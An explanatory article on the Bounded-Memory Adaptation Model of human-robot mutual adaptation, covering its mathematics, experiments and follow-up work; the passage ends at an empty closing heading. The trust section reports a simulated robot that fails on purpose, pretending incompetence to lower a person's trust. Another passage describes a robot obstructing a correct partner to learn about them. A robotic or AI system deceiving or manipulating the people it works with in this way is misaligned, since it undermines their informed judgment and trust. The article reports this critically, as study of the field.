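# Stefanos Nikolaidis's bounded-memory model of human-robot mutual adaptation

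## The problem of a robot that knows a better way

The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model (BAM) is a mathematical model of how a person working with a robot may give up their own way of doing a task and adopt the robot's. Stefanos Nikolaidis, Anton Kuznetsov, David Hsu and Siddhartha Srinivasa introduced it in 2016 in the field of human-robot interaction. A robot that plans with the model estimates how willing its partner is to change, then either steers the partner towards the strategy with the higher programmed value or follows the partner's own.

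In the running example, a person and HERB, a mobile robot with arms, have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door (Goal A) or the room (Goal B). HERB's sensor points forward, so under Goal A the robot can see the exit and avoid collisions on the way out. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore assume that A is the better strategy. The person does not have this information and may well prefer B.

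In their experiments, the researchers gave people a reason to prefer Goal B by starting the table turned slightly counter-clockwise, which made that goal look closer. Choosing B was therefore sensible given what participants could see. The table moved only when both partners turned it the same way, so if they disagreed, one of them had to yield.

The researchers stipulated that A is better by writing its higher value into the robot's program. No team ever took the table through the door to test this, because the table existed only in video clips and each trial ended as soon as it reached one of the two positions.

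### Following and insisting

One answer is for the robot to learn what the person wants and do that. Nikolaidis had already helped to build such a method, called cross-training, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted it from human teams whose members learn each other's jobs by swapping them. Person and robot rehearse in a virtual environment. In the forward phase, each does its own job, and the program counts what the person does in each situation to estimate what they will do next time. In the rotation phase, the person does the robot's job, and the program adds a fixed bonus to the value of every action the person chooses. It then recomputes the robot's plan, and the cycle starts again.

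Nikolaidis and Shah tested this with 36 people who placed screws for an industrial robot to drill. Some wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and others wanted each one drilled as it went in. The researchers deliberately started the robot on a plan that conflicted with the participant's stated preference. One group cross-trained, while the other graded each robot action as good, neutral or bad, a standard way of teaching a machine by reward. On a five-point scale, the cross-trained group rated the robot's trustworthiness at 4.05 on average, compared with 3.00 from the other group. Among the 20 participants who liked to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one, those who had cross-trained spent 71% more time moving at the same time as the robot and 41% less time waiting for it than those who had not.

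The drilling task had no outside standard for ranking one order above another. Nikolaidis and Shah left completion time out of their measures because it depended largely on which strategy the person preferred. The table task does have such a standard, and the same procedure works against it. Suppose the designers give turning towards A a higher starting value because of the door. In the rotation phase, the person takes the robot's part and turns towards B, so the program adds the bonus to B. The bonus has to be large relative to the starting values, or the person's input would never change the robot's behaviour, but a bonus that large also overrides the designers' preference for A. The team therefore learns to carry out the worse strategy fluently.

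Calling cross-training "one-way" is open to some argument. Nikolaidis and Shah described it as a two-way process in which the person can adapt too, and eight of their 36 participants did change their preference during training. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) nonetheless class it as adaptation of the robot to the human, on the ground that the algorithm has no model of how people change and so cannot choose robot actions to bring about a change. That seems fair, even though a person may come round to Goal A during cross-training.

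The opposite approach is to program the robot to turn the table towards A whatever its partner does. The person must then give in, or the table never moves. This robot is hard to beat if the only measure is where the table ends up on a single occasion. But Nikolaidis and colleagues object that people may lose trust in a machine that ignores them, and then work with it less well or stop using it. They rely on earlier research, including a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of what affects trust in human-robot interaction. Their worry about the long run is plausible, but a task that lasts a few minutes can show a drop in reported trust and hardly whether people would stop using the robot as a result.

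BAM is meant for a robot whose behaviour falls between these two. The robot starts turning towards A, watches what the person does, and keeps going or gives way accordingly.

### The two papers

By the 2016 paper, Nikolaidis had moved from MIT to the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Kuznetsov and Srinivasa also worked. Hsu was at the National University of Singapore. Most earlier research had dealt with adaptation in one direction at a time. Many systems learned a person's preferences or intentions, while other studies recorded people adapting to robots. In one of these, the assisted-walking study of Ikemoto and colleagues (2012), the robot used a person's feedback to improve its behaviour, which in turn influenced the physical support the person gave. Both partners adapted, but the robot did not reason about the person's adaptation.

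Nikolaidis and his three co-authors presented the model at the 2016 ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, together with a planning method and an online experiment whose final sample was 69 people. They were motivated by human teams, in which mutual adaptation improves performance, and said they believed the same holds for teams of humans and robots.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa published the journal article in 2017 in *The International Journal of Robotics Research*. It repeats the model and the first experiment, renames the goals (Goal 1 and Goal 2 in the conference paper) and adds new studies. In one, 43 people carried the table repeatedly so that the researchers could follow trust and willingness to adapt over time. The researchers also devised a second task, in which a person and the robot meet in a hallway and must end up on opposite sides. One group of 65 people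 did only the hallway task. Another 58 did it after the table task, so that the researchers could test whether people who refuse to adapt in one task also tend to refuse in the next.

### Whose reward the robot maximises

In his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) places cross-training and BAM in one framework. He treats the collaboration as a game between the robot and the human. At every step, each player acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome is by that player's standards. The robot's reward is R<sup>R</sup> and the human's is R<sup>H</sup>. The robot should maximize its own total reward, given its best prediction of what the human will do.

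A shorter summary under the same title, by Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), sorts the methods by how the robot's reward relates to the human's. In a leader-assistant team (called leader-follower in the thesis), the two rewards are identical, R<sup>R</sup> = R<sup>H</sup>. The human's preference defines success, and the robot has to learn it, as in cross-training. In a team of equal partners, which is the case BAM addresses, the rewards differ, R<sup>R</sup> ≠ R<sup>H</sup>, because the robot has information that the human lacks. Following the human is then no longer the robot's best option, and it may use its sensor information to guide the human instead.

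Both names come from Shah, Wiken and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System*, which uses "equal partners" differently. Chaski is a program that chooses and schedules a robot's jobs while a person works alongside it. Equal partners in that system have equal authority. Each chooses their own actions and timing, and assumes that the others do the same. The definition does not involve differing rewards. Shah and colleagues also assume that teammates fully know one another's capabilities, but the problem in the table example arises because the person does not know the robot's capabilities.

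Nikolaidis's use of "equal" overstates the person's role, because the robot maximises R<sup>R</sup> and uses the person's own reward only to predict how they will behave. The person can hold out for Goal B and get it, but has no say in how much B is worth. The formula also doesn't include the superior information that is supposed to justify this arrangement. A robot whose designers had got the values wrong would also satisfy R<sup>R</sup> ≠ R<sup>H</sup>, and it would steer willing partners towards the worse strategy in the same way.

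There is also more than one way to model the table task. The 2017 journal article gives the human and robot a single shared reward. This is arguably the more natural description, since both have the same goal of getting the table out of the room and differ only on which orientation will achieve it. The later framework represents that difference in knowledge as a difference in reward.

### Decision processes, with the table as example

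To work out what the robot should do, the researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step when the outcome of an action is uncertain. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the components of the model, which apply easily to the table task.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here it includes the angle of the table and the recent moves of both partners. An *action* is something the robot can do in one step, such as turning the table a little clockwise, towards A, or counter-clockwise, towards B. The model gives a probability for each state that might follow. Most of the uncertainty comes from the person, because the table turns only if they push the same way as the robot.

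The *reward* is positive when the table reaches either goal and higher at A. A *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot maximises the expected value of

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

where R(t) is the reward at step t. Kaelbling and colleagues offer a second reading of γ, as the chance at each step that the task carries on at all.

An example with invented numbers shows how discounting affects the table-carrying task. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, either goal is three turns away, and γ is 0.9. If the robot goes along with B at once, the team earns 8 × 0.9³, or about 5.8. If the robot holds out for A and the person gives in after two steps of deadlock, the team earns 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. After three steps of deadlock, the team earns about 5.3, so the robot would have done better to give way at the start.

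In both papers the reward is zero everywhere except at the two goals, so a disagreement is penalized only through the delay it causes. The reward does not account for lost trust, the main objection to a robot that always insists. In his thesis, Nikolaidis also gives a version with a separate penalty for every step on which the two partners disagree.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state the robot could be in. Solving the decision process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. In an ordinary, fully observed process, the outcomes of the robot's actions may be uncertain, but the robot always observes its current state.

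That condition does not hold in the table-turning task, because the robot cannot observe its partner's willingness to switch strategies, which Nikolaidis and his co-authors call adaptability. The robot can instead hold a *belief*, a probability for each value the hidden quantity might take, and its policy must specify an action for each belief. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that acting as if the most likely value were certain is not good enough in general, because a robot that is very unsure may do best to find out more first. Their framework does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do both. A push towards A turns the table if the person goes along with it, and still provides evidence about their adaptability if they resist.

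Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, because the space of possible beliefs grows very quickly with the number of states. The mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP) reduces the computation by separating what the robot can see from what it must infer. *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, by Ong, Png, Hsu and colleagues, gives the example of a robot with a compass but no satellite positioning, which knows which way it faces but not where it is. It also describes an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations. If everything is uncertain, a belief must cover 12,500 combinations. If a good pressure sensor and a gyroscope provide the depth and orientation, the belief covers only the 100 positions.

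The table task divides in the same way. The robot can observe the table's angle and both partners' moves, and its belief covers only the human's adaptability. Nikolaidis's thesis considers the task with adaptability either known or unknown to the robot. If it is known, an ordinary decision process is enough, and the robot can work out before the first push whether holding out for Goal A is worthwhile. Otherwise, the robot has to push and see how its partner responds.

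## How the model represents a person who may adapt

When a person pushes against the robot, the robot can learn how willing they are to adapt only if it can predict how more and less willing partners behave. BAM makes that prediction by using both partners' recent moves to calculate a probability for the person's next move, with the person's adaptability, α, as the only unknown.

### From recent moves to the next one

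The designers first list the modes, which are ways of doing the task that specify what both partners do in every situation. The table task has two modes, one in which both partners keep turning the table towards goal A and one in which both keep turning it towards goal B.

In their journal article, Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that the person considers only the last k steps and ignores everything earlier. For each mode μ, they count how many of those steps the person (H) and the robot (R) spent on it:

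φ<sup>H</sup>(μ) = Σ<sub>i=1…k</sub> [μ<sup>H</sup><sub>i</sub> = μ]  and  φ<sup>R</sup>(μ) = Σ<sub>i=1…k</sub> [μ<sup>R</sup><sub>i</sub> = μ]

Here μ<sup>H</sup><sub>i</sub> is the mode the person followed i steps ago, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The most frequent mode then counts as that partner's current one:

μ<sup>H</sup> = arg max<sub>μ</sub> φ<sup>H</sup>(μ)  and  μ<sup>R</sup> = arg max<sub>μ</sub> φ<sup>R</sup>(μ)

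If the two differ, the person's next action comes from

- the robot's mode, μ<sup>R</sup>, with probability α
- their own mode, μ<sup>H</sup>, with probability 1 − α.

Someone with α = 0 never switches, and someone with α = 1 switches at the next step. For values in between, the first switch takes an average of 1/α steps of continued disagreement, or four steps for α = 0.25.

The model also allows a small probability, ε, that the person takes an action from neither mode. The other two probabilities must shrink slightly to make room for ε, though the papers do not write out this adjustment. After an action from neither mode, the robot does not update its estimate of α, but it includes the action in the history from the next step on. The table task has only two modes, and the partners' modes cover both when they disagree, so ε can matter there only when they agree.

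Take a person with α = 0.25 who prefers Goal B, and let k be 3. At the first step, with no history, the person turns towards B, the robot turns towards A, and the table doesn't move. At the second step, the person's mode is B and the robot's is A, so the person switches to A with probability 0.25. Suppose they turn towards B again. At the third step, the probability is still 0.25, because the formula doesn't account for growing impatience. This time they turn towards A, and the table moves.

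The person's last three moves are B, B and A, so their most frequent mode is still B even though they have just chosen A. If the robot keeps turning towards A, the person has only a 0.25 chance of choosing A again and a 0.75 chance of going back to B. Their current mode becomes A only when two of their last three moves are A. With k = 1, a single move to A would have been enough.

### Why a short memory

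The general idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used the term "bounded rationality" when he argued that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. Nikolaidis and his co-authors think it fits a task in which the person has little time to respond and is unsure what the robot will do. The cut-off after a fixed number of steps comes from game theory.

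Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, defined a strategy with bounded recall as one that depends only on a fixed number of the other player's latest moves. They wanted to know when rational players will settle on the outcome that is best for both. One of their examples resembles the table task. Each player gets 2 if they coordinate on one option, 1 if they coordinate on the other, and 0 otherwise. Coordinating on the worse option is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and it remains an equilibrium however many times they repeat the game.

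Aumann and Sorin proved that the players end up close to the best outcome if the game is long, neither player randomises, and each sees a small chance that the other is an automaton with bounded recall. The limit on recall is essential because players must be willing to experiment, and an automaton that never forgot could punish one experiment for ever.

This theorem is about players who know the payoffs, whereas the person carrying the table does not know that A is better. The theorem gives BAM a respectable definition, but the claim that people consider only their last few moves needs separate evidence.

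Powers and Shoham's motive in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (2005) was closer to the robot's problem, because they were designing a program to play repeated games against opponents that also adapt. If an opponent's behaviour can depend on the entire history, the program learns nothing about it within a single game, because each history occurs only once. If only the last k rounds matter, the same situations recur and the program can count what the opponent does in each. They also described a game in which the action that always looks better earns 2 a round against an opponent that learns, while sticking to the other action earns 3 once the opponent has adjusted. A robot that holds out for Goal A takes much the same risk, since its choice pays off only if the person adapts.

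In the summary of their research programme, Nikolaidis and colleagues object to the obvious alternative to BAM, which is to compute an equilibrium and have the robot play its part. The robot may not know what the person values, and people do not reliably choose what is best even by their own standards. An exhaustive search for equilibria takes too much computation in most cases. Even if both partners want the same thing, there are usually several equilibria and no signal from which the robot could predict the person's choice.

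For the table task, the last objection seems to me the decisive one. Turning together towards A and turning together towards B are both equilibria, so the robot can't use the analysis to choose between them. Finding the equilibria can still help earlier, as one way to list the modes.

### The pilot with a one-step memory

The researchers tried k = 1 in a pilot study with 30 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most participants rated their satisfaction and trust highly, but some were strongly dissatisfied. This problem occurred in 23% of cases, or about seven of the 30, when the person and the robot switched strategies at the same moment and then switched back, like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side.

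The journal article describes one such case. The person pushes towards B twice while the robot pushes towards A. The robot then concludes that the person will not adapt and switches to B, just as the person switches to A. On the fourth move, the person switches back to B.

With k = 1, the robot considers only the third move, when the person followed A and the robot followed B. It therefore interprets the person's return to B as adaptation, raises its estimate of α, and does not give way, even though the person is insisting on B. With k = 3, the person's earlier moves are B, B, A and the robot's are A, A, B. The most frequent modes are B for the person and A for the robot, so the same return to B counts as a refusal to adapt, and the robot gives way.

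Even with a three-step memory, swapping could still look like adaptation. If the person and robot had kept swapping through the fifth move, the last three moves would have been A, B, A for the person and B, A, B for the robot, and the person's next return to B would again have looked like adaptation. In the traced case, the robot stops swapping before that can happen.

Longer memory greatly increases the number of states because the robot has to store both partners' modes at each remembered step. With |M| modes and a memory of k steps, each table position has |M|<sup>2k</sup> possible histories. Two modes give 4 histories for k = 1, 64 for k = 3 and 1,024 for k = 5. Three modes would give 729 for k = 3. The researchers' version of the table task, with k = 3, had 734 observable states, or 3,670 after combining each with five possible values of α.

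Storing modes already requires far fewer states than storing the full record of positions and actions. With ten table positions and two actions for each partner, a three-step record would give 640,000 states, compared with 640 for modes. A long memory also makes the robot slow to notice when a person changes their mind. With k = 9, a person would have to make five moves in the new direction before their most frequent mode changed.

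Nikolaidis and his co-authors chose k = 3 because they found it described behaviour in this task accurately, but they report no comparison with k = 2 or k = 4. In a later experiment with a joystick-controlled arm, they went back to k = 1 because most people who changed their preference were reacting to the robot's previous action. k is therefore best read as a setting for a particular task rather than a measure of how much people remember.

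### What the designers must assume

The designers need a full list of modes in advance, with a value for each. They can write the list by hand, group recorded demonstrations into clusters, or assume that people head efficiently for one of a few known destinations. The model does not represent a person who invents a third way of moving the table, except through the small allowance for ε.

Both partners must also be able to infer each other's mode from their actions. This is easy with the table, where each direction of turning belongs to one mode. It is not always possible in the joystick task of *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), where a person steers a robot arm towards one of two bottles. Moving straight ahead is compatible with either bottle, and people sometimes overshoot or push the stick the wrong way. The researchers therefore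 made the person's mode a second hidden quantity. They also set the chance that the person switches to a given robot mode to α multiplied by the probability the person assigns to the robot following that mode. An ambiguous move by the robot is then less likely to change the person's plan.

A third assumption is that α stays constant throughout a task. The 2016 paper by Nikolaidis and colleagues describes α as a willingness each person brings to the task, and whether it carries over between tasks has to be tested by experiment. It does seem to depend on how the robot communicates its goal. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) added a separate number, compliance, for the chance that a person follows a spoken command. In its online experiment, everyone switched to the robot's goal when the robot could give commands as well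 as turn the table, compared with 60% when it could only turn the table. So α is better understood as willingness to follow the robot's actions than as general flexibility.

Finally, the model treats adaptation as copying, so the person either switches to the robot's mode or keeps their own. α is the same whether the robot's mode is better or worse. The formula leaves out what the person thinks the robot can do and whether they expect it to give way. Nikolaidis and his coauthors limit their claims to fairly fast tasks with well-defined steps. They expect much more complex behaviour when people reflect on a long history or on each other's beliefs, as in poker.

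### Learning about the robot instead of copying it

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a person who learns about the robot instead of copying it. In the task, a person and a robot clear two bottles and two cups from a table over three rounds, scoring a point for each object placed in a bin. The robot may knock a bin off the table when it reaches for the nearer bottle, because it lacks the location of one of the bins. It also cannot lift the farther bottle until someone empties the water from it. The person knows neither fact at the start. Someone who sees the bin fall will probably clear the robot's path next time, but still has no reason to empty the farther bottle.

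In this model, α is the probability that the person learns the true payoffs of the action the robot has just taken. The person then chooses the best response to that action, based on their possibly incomplete knowledge of the payoffs. They never forget what they have learned, so this model also omits the bounded-memory assumption.

The researchers set α to 0.9, and with their payoffs, a robot that overestimates how much one lesson teaches the person can choose the worse plan. If the robot goes for both bottles from the start, the team scores 0 in the first round, but the person will probably learn what to do and the team can then score 4 a round. The expected total is about 7.6. A robot that assumes one lesson teaches the person everything will start with the nearer bottle, for 1 point, and expect a total of about 8.6. If the person has learned only about that bottle, the team scores 0 in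 the second round and the expected total falls to 4.6.

In a test with 60 people, the robot that allowed for partial learning earned a higher average reward than the robot that did not. Its reward was 42% higher when neither robot could tell directly whether the person had learned, and 52% higher when both could. After the first round, six of the ten people in one group with the other robot had not worked out that they should empty the far bottle.

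This is good evidence against complete adaptation in a task with several separate things to learn. However, the comparison robot was not BAM, and the new model would do poorly with the table-carrying task. In that task, the table doesn't move when the person and robot push against each other, so a person who always chose the best response to the robot's push would match it every time. The model would therefore include no stubborn partners, whom BAM was designed to handle. Which model is better depends on whether people resist the robot's plan because they misjudge its abilities or because they want to keep their own.

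### Newer models of the partner

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) relaxes BAM's restriction that people change course only to join the robot. Its robot helps a person cook, and the person may switch recipes for any reason. The robot tracks several possible explanations of the person's actions and checks them against a stored bank of policies. When it detects a change, it reconsiders which past actions still count as evidence. It also chooses helpful actions that encourage the person to reveal the new goal. In an environment with up to 30 recipes, the method found the right goal quickly after a switch and outperformed three other prediction methods.

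Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, do not assume that α is constant. They use level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps of strategic thought, not BAM's history length. The simplest simulated person ignores the robot. The robot's first policy is the best response to that person, the next simulated person's policy is the best response to that robot policy, and so on.

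During the task, the robot compares what happens with what each candidate person would have done. It keeps a running error for each candidate,

new total = λ × old total + latest error

and gives higher probability to candidates with smaller totals. When λ is below 1, old evidence fades gradually, so the estimate can follow a person whose behaviour drifts. The candidates are still fixed in advance, and the tests used only simulated people.

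Learned models of a particular partner can also span more than one task. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), the robot updates its estimates of a person's speed and movements over repeated work cycles, then plans its schedule and motions to save time and keep its distance. A user study found that this improved teamwork. These estimates describe the person in much more detail than a single α, but the robot uses them to learn to work around the person's habits, while BAM estimates the chance that the person will change their plan if the robot keeps to its own.

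## How the robot decides whether to insist or give way

With a new partner, the robot has to estimate α from the person's actions and decide when to give way. Nikolaidis and colleagues handle both with a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP).

The researchers limited α to five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) because they found these were enough to capture the behaviour they saw. Each value can be paired with any of the 734 observable states of table angle and recent modes, so the full problem has 3,670 states.

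Even this problem is impractical to solve exactly, because the robot needs an action for every possible belief and there are infinitely many ways to spread probability over five values. The researchers used SARSOP, an approximate method that concentrates on the beliefs the robot would reach if it acted well. SARSOP computes a solution before the task begins. During the task, the robot takes the action the solution specifies for its current belief, watches what the person does, and updates the belief.

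### What a refusal reveals

To update its belief, the robot takes each value of α and multiplies its probability by the chance that someone with that α would have made the move it just saw. It then rescales the five results so that they add up to 1:

b′(α) = η × P(person's move | recent modes, α) × b(α)

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one and η is the rescaling factor. The published formula also covers hidden quantities that change over time and actions with random effects. The table task has neither, so the formula reduces to this one.

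When the partners' modes differ, the person keeps their own with probability 1 − α and switches to the robot's with probability α. If the robot starts with all five values of α equally likely, and we ignore the small allowance ε for unexpected actions, its belief about α changes as follows.

| What the robot has seen | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
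| One refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| One switch | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The mean is also the robot's estimate of the chance that the person will switch at the next step. A single refusal rules out α = 1, because a person with that value would have switched at once.

The robot can learn about α only by disagreeing with its partner, because a willing person and a stubborn one would both carry on as before while the partners agree. The first disagreement doesn't count as a refusal, however. The person has not yet seen the robot follow any mode, so they can't be declining to adopt it, and the belief stays uniform.

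### When another push is worthwhile

A simplified example shows how the belief leads to a decision. It uses the values that Nikolaidis and colleagues chose for their later speech study: 20 for Goal A, 15 for Goal B and a discount factor of 0.9. In this example, both goals are equally far away, so the time spent turning the table doesn't affect the comparison.

If the robot gives way now, the team earns 15. If it insists for one more step, the person switches with probability p, the mean of the belief, and the team earns 20. If the person refuses, the team has lost a step, the robot gives way, and the reward falls to 15 × 0.9 = 13.5. Insisting once more is therefore worth

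20p + 13.5(1 − p)

which is more than 15 only if p is above about 0.23. At the start, p is 0.5 and insisting is worth 16.75. After one informative refusal it is worth 15.13, barely more than giving way. After two it is worth 14.58, so the robot gives way. By then the person has pushed towards B three times, counting the first disagreement.

A small change in A's value can change when the robot gives way. If A were worth 19, the robot would give way after one informative refusal, and if A were worth 30, it would hold out until the fourth. In one case that Nikolaidis and colleagues trace step by step, the robot gave way after a single informative refusal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the simplified rule produces that behaviour when A is worth 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as B. Below that range, the robot gives way before any informative refusal.

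The starting belief also affects when the robot gives way. If the designers gave α = 0 twice the weight of each other value, the mean α would drop to about 0.18 after one refusal, and the robot would give way. For the speech study, the researchers replaced the uniform belief with one learned from data. They had people work with a robot that never gave way and estimated each person's α as the number of switches divided by the number of disagreements.

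The illustration leaves out two complications that the full MOMDP includes. With a three-step memory, a person who switches once may go back to B, which slightly lowers the value of insisting. The person may also switch to A just as the robot switches to B, as happened in the pilot study, which slightly lowers the value of giving way.

The robot gives way only because a deadlock delays the reward. Its decision does not take trust into account. With a discount factor of 0.99, delay would reduce the reward's value so little that the robot in the illustration would keep insisting until the eighth informative refusal, however much this annoyed its partner.

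### Disagreeing in order to find out

An information-seeking action is one the robot takes at least partly to learn something. In the table task, the robot gives up nothing by doing this, because pushing towards A is also the best first move with a willing partner.

The two purposes can conflict in a longer task. Nikolaidis and colleagues imagine a team that has to move a table out of a room and then through a narrow corridor, where disagreement might set the team back more. The robot might then disagree with the person while still in the room to learn how they react, even if their choice there is already the best one. That would be efficient over the whole task, but it would mean obstructing someone who is right.

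Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for ways to test a person's goal that also advance the task. Their robot steers people towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. Someone mixing batter could be making pancakes or muffins, so the robot learns little from watching them mix it. For each situation, the robot predicts the person's next action under every possible goal and adds up the differences between the predictions. It then looks several moves ahead for an action that balances gaining information against making progress on the task.

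Ghose and colleagues found that this method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives they tested, both in a cooking task with up to 30 meals and in a game of hide-and-seek. Their robot assumes that the person's goal stays fixed and influences the person only to discover it, whereas a robot using BAM also tries to change the goal.

### When the person cannot block the robot

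A robot has reason to yield to avoid a deadlock only if the person can cause one. In the two-bottle joystick task of Nikolaidis and colleagues, the person cannot, because only the robot arm's movements change the state of the task. A robot rewarded solely for reaching the better bottle would therefore go there every time and ignore the joystick.

The researchers therefore added a penalty for disagreement. The reward was 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other. Each step of clear disagreement subtracted 0.32, so about three such steps cancelled out the better bottle's advantage. For an ambiguous movement, they multiplied the penalty by the probability that the person would read the movement as heading for the other bottle.

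Because the person's goal was hidden too, the robot's belief covered ten combinations of five values of α and two goals. With 52 observable states, the model had 520 states in total. Once the robot was confident that both partners were heading for the same bottle, it copied the joystick commands.

In simulations, even people with α = 0 sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle. They might begin by moving straight ahead, which fits either goal, and by the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, it was so close to its own bottle that it kept going. So a stubborn person is less able to block the robot's choice here than in the table task.

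The robot's behaviour also depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In further simulations for his thesis, Nikolaidis found that with any penalty smaller than 0.32, the robot went to its own bottle whatever the person did. At 0.45 or more, it almost always followed the person. Mutual adaptation therefore occurred only within a narrow range, and the experiment used a value at the edge of that range.

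That experiment had 51 participants, each of whom worked with one of three robots. After two practice sessions, each participant said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as better. Each participant then did the task three times. One robot used the full model, another helped the person reach whichever bottle they seemed to want, and the third always went to the bottle it was programmed to treat as better.

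Nine of the 16 people with the mutual-adaptation robot went to the robot's bottle in the final trial, and 12 did so at least once. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. With the preference-following robot, 15 of 17 people kept their own choice in every trial. This is good evidence that the robot's behaviour caused the switching.

Team performance, measured by the average reward, was highest with the robot that always went to its own bottle and lowest with the one that followed the participant's preference. The "better" bottle was defined as the one the participant had not chosen, so the reward measures how often people ended up with the robot's choice and is weak evidence of how well the teams worked.

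People who worked with the mutual-adaptation robot rated their trust in it at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than the rating from people whose robot ignored them. They also rated the collaboration more highly. The trust results are harder to interpret because the researchers warned everyone except the group whose robot ignored them that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. That group may have lost trust partly because they weren't warned that their joystick might do nothing.

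The preference-following robot received the highest trust ratings. The difference between its ratings and the mutual-adaptation robot's was not statistically significant, but with 16 and 17 people in the two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't establish that steering people doesn't reduce their trust.

### Trust as something the robot estimates

Because the robot was so sensitive to the penalty, Nikolaidis suggested making trust a separate hidden variable and including it in the reward. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) made trust a hidden variable but did not include it in the reward.

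In the task, a robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person can step in and move any object instead. The team earns 1 point for each bottle the robot clears, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses nothing if the robot drops a bottle, but loses 4 points if it drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass. If the person steps in, the team earns nothing for that object.

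The robot keeps a belief about the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues used data from 222 online participants to learn how trust changes after each outcome and how it affects the decision to step in. In their model, higher trust raises b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed. The probability that the person lets the robot go ahead is then

S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

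where S converts any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. Someone who gives the robot a 75% chance with the glass expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0 points, so they are equally likely to stop it or let it continue. Adding trust improved the model's fit to the data only slightly, and it took extra parameters to do so.

A robot that ignored trust went for the valuable glass first, and many people stopped it. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles, where failure carried no penalty, and left the glass until last. In an online test with 201 people, participants stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can when the robot was trust-aware. With a real arm and 20 people, they stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. The trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both tests, although the change in average trust did not differ significantly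 between the groups.

The robot in those tests never failed. Chen and colleagues then simulated one that would break the glass nine times out of ten and could fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person let it proceed, the robot inferred that they trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. This strategy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

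Even here, the reward depends only on what happens to the objects, not on trust itself, so the robot raises or lowers trust according to which will earn more reward. There is a good case for lowering trust when the alternative is broken glass. But the robot lowers it by pretending to be bad at handling bottles, and Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect it to deceive them.

Other researchers have extended the approach. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a robot that plans to correct the partners' beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities. This improved team performance and increased trust. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), the person supervises the robot and may take over when their trust is low.

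Over repeated encounters, people learn how the robot behaves, which BAM does not account for. If a self-driving car always gives way, for example, other drivers may stop letting it merge. Earlier methods dealt with this by making the robot unpredictable, but Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) found in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* that unpredictability made people trust the robot less.

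Their car estimates how far the other driver sees it as assertive or defensive. It then chooses actions using a weighted cost,

β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

subject to a limit on how badly it may do at the immediate task. The influence cost is high when the driver thinks the car will always yield, and the trust cost is high when the car behaves erratically. In a user study, people trusted this car significantly more than one that relied on unpredictability, and it performed about as well. Unlike BAM, this method does put a price on losing trust, although what Mun and colleagues actually build into the cost is predictability.

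### Steering people without giving reasons

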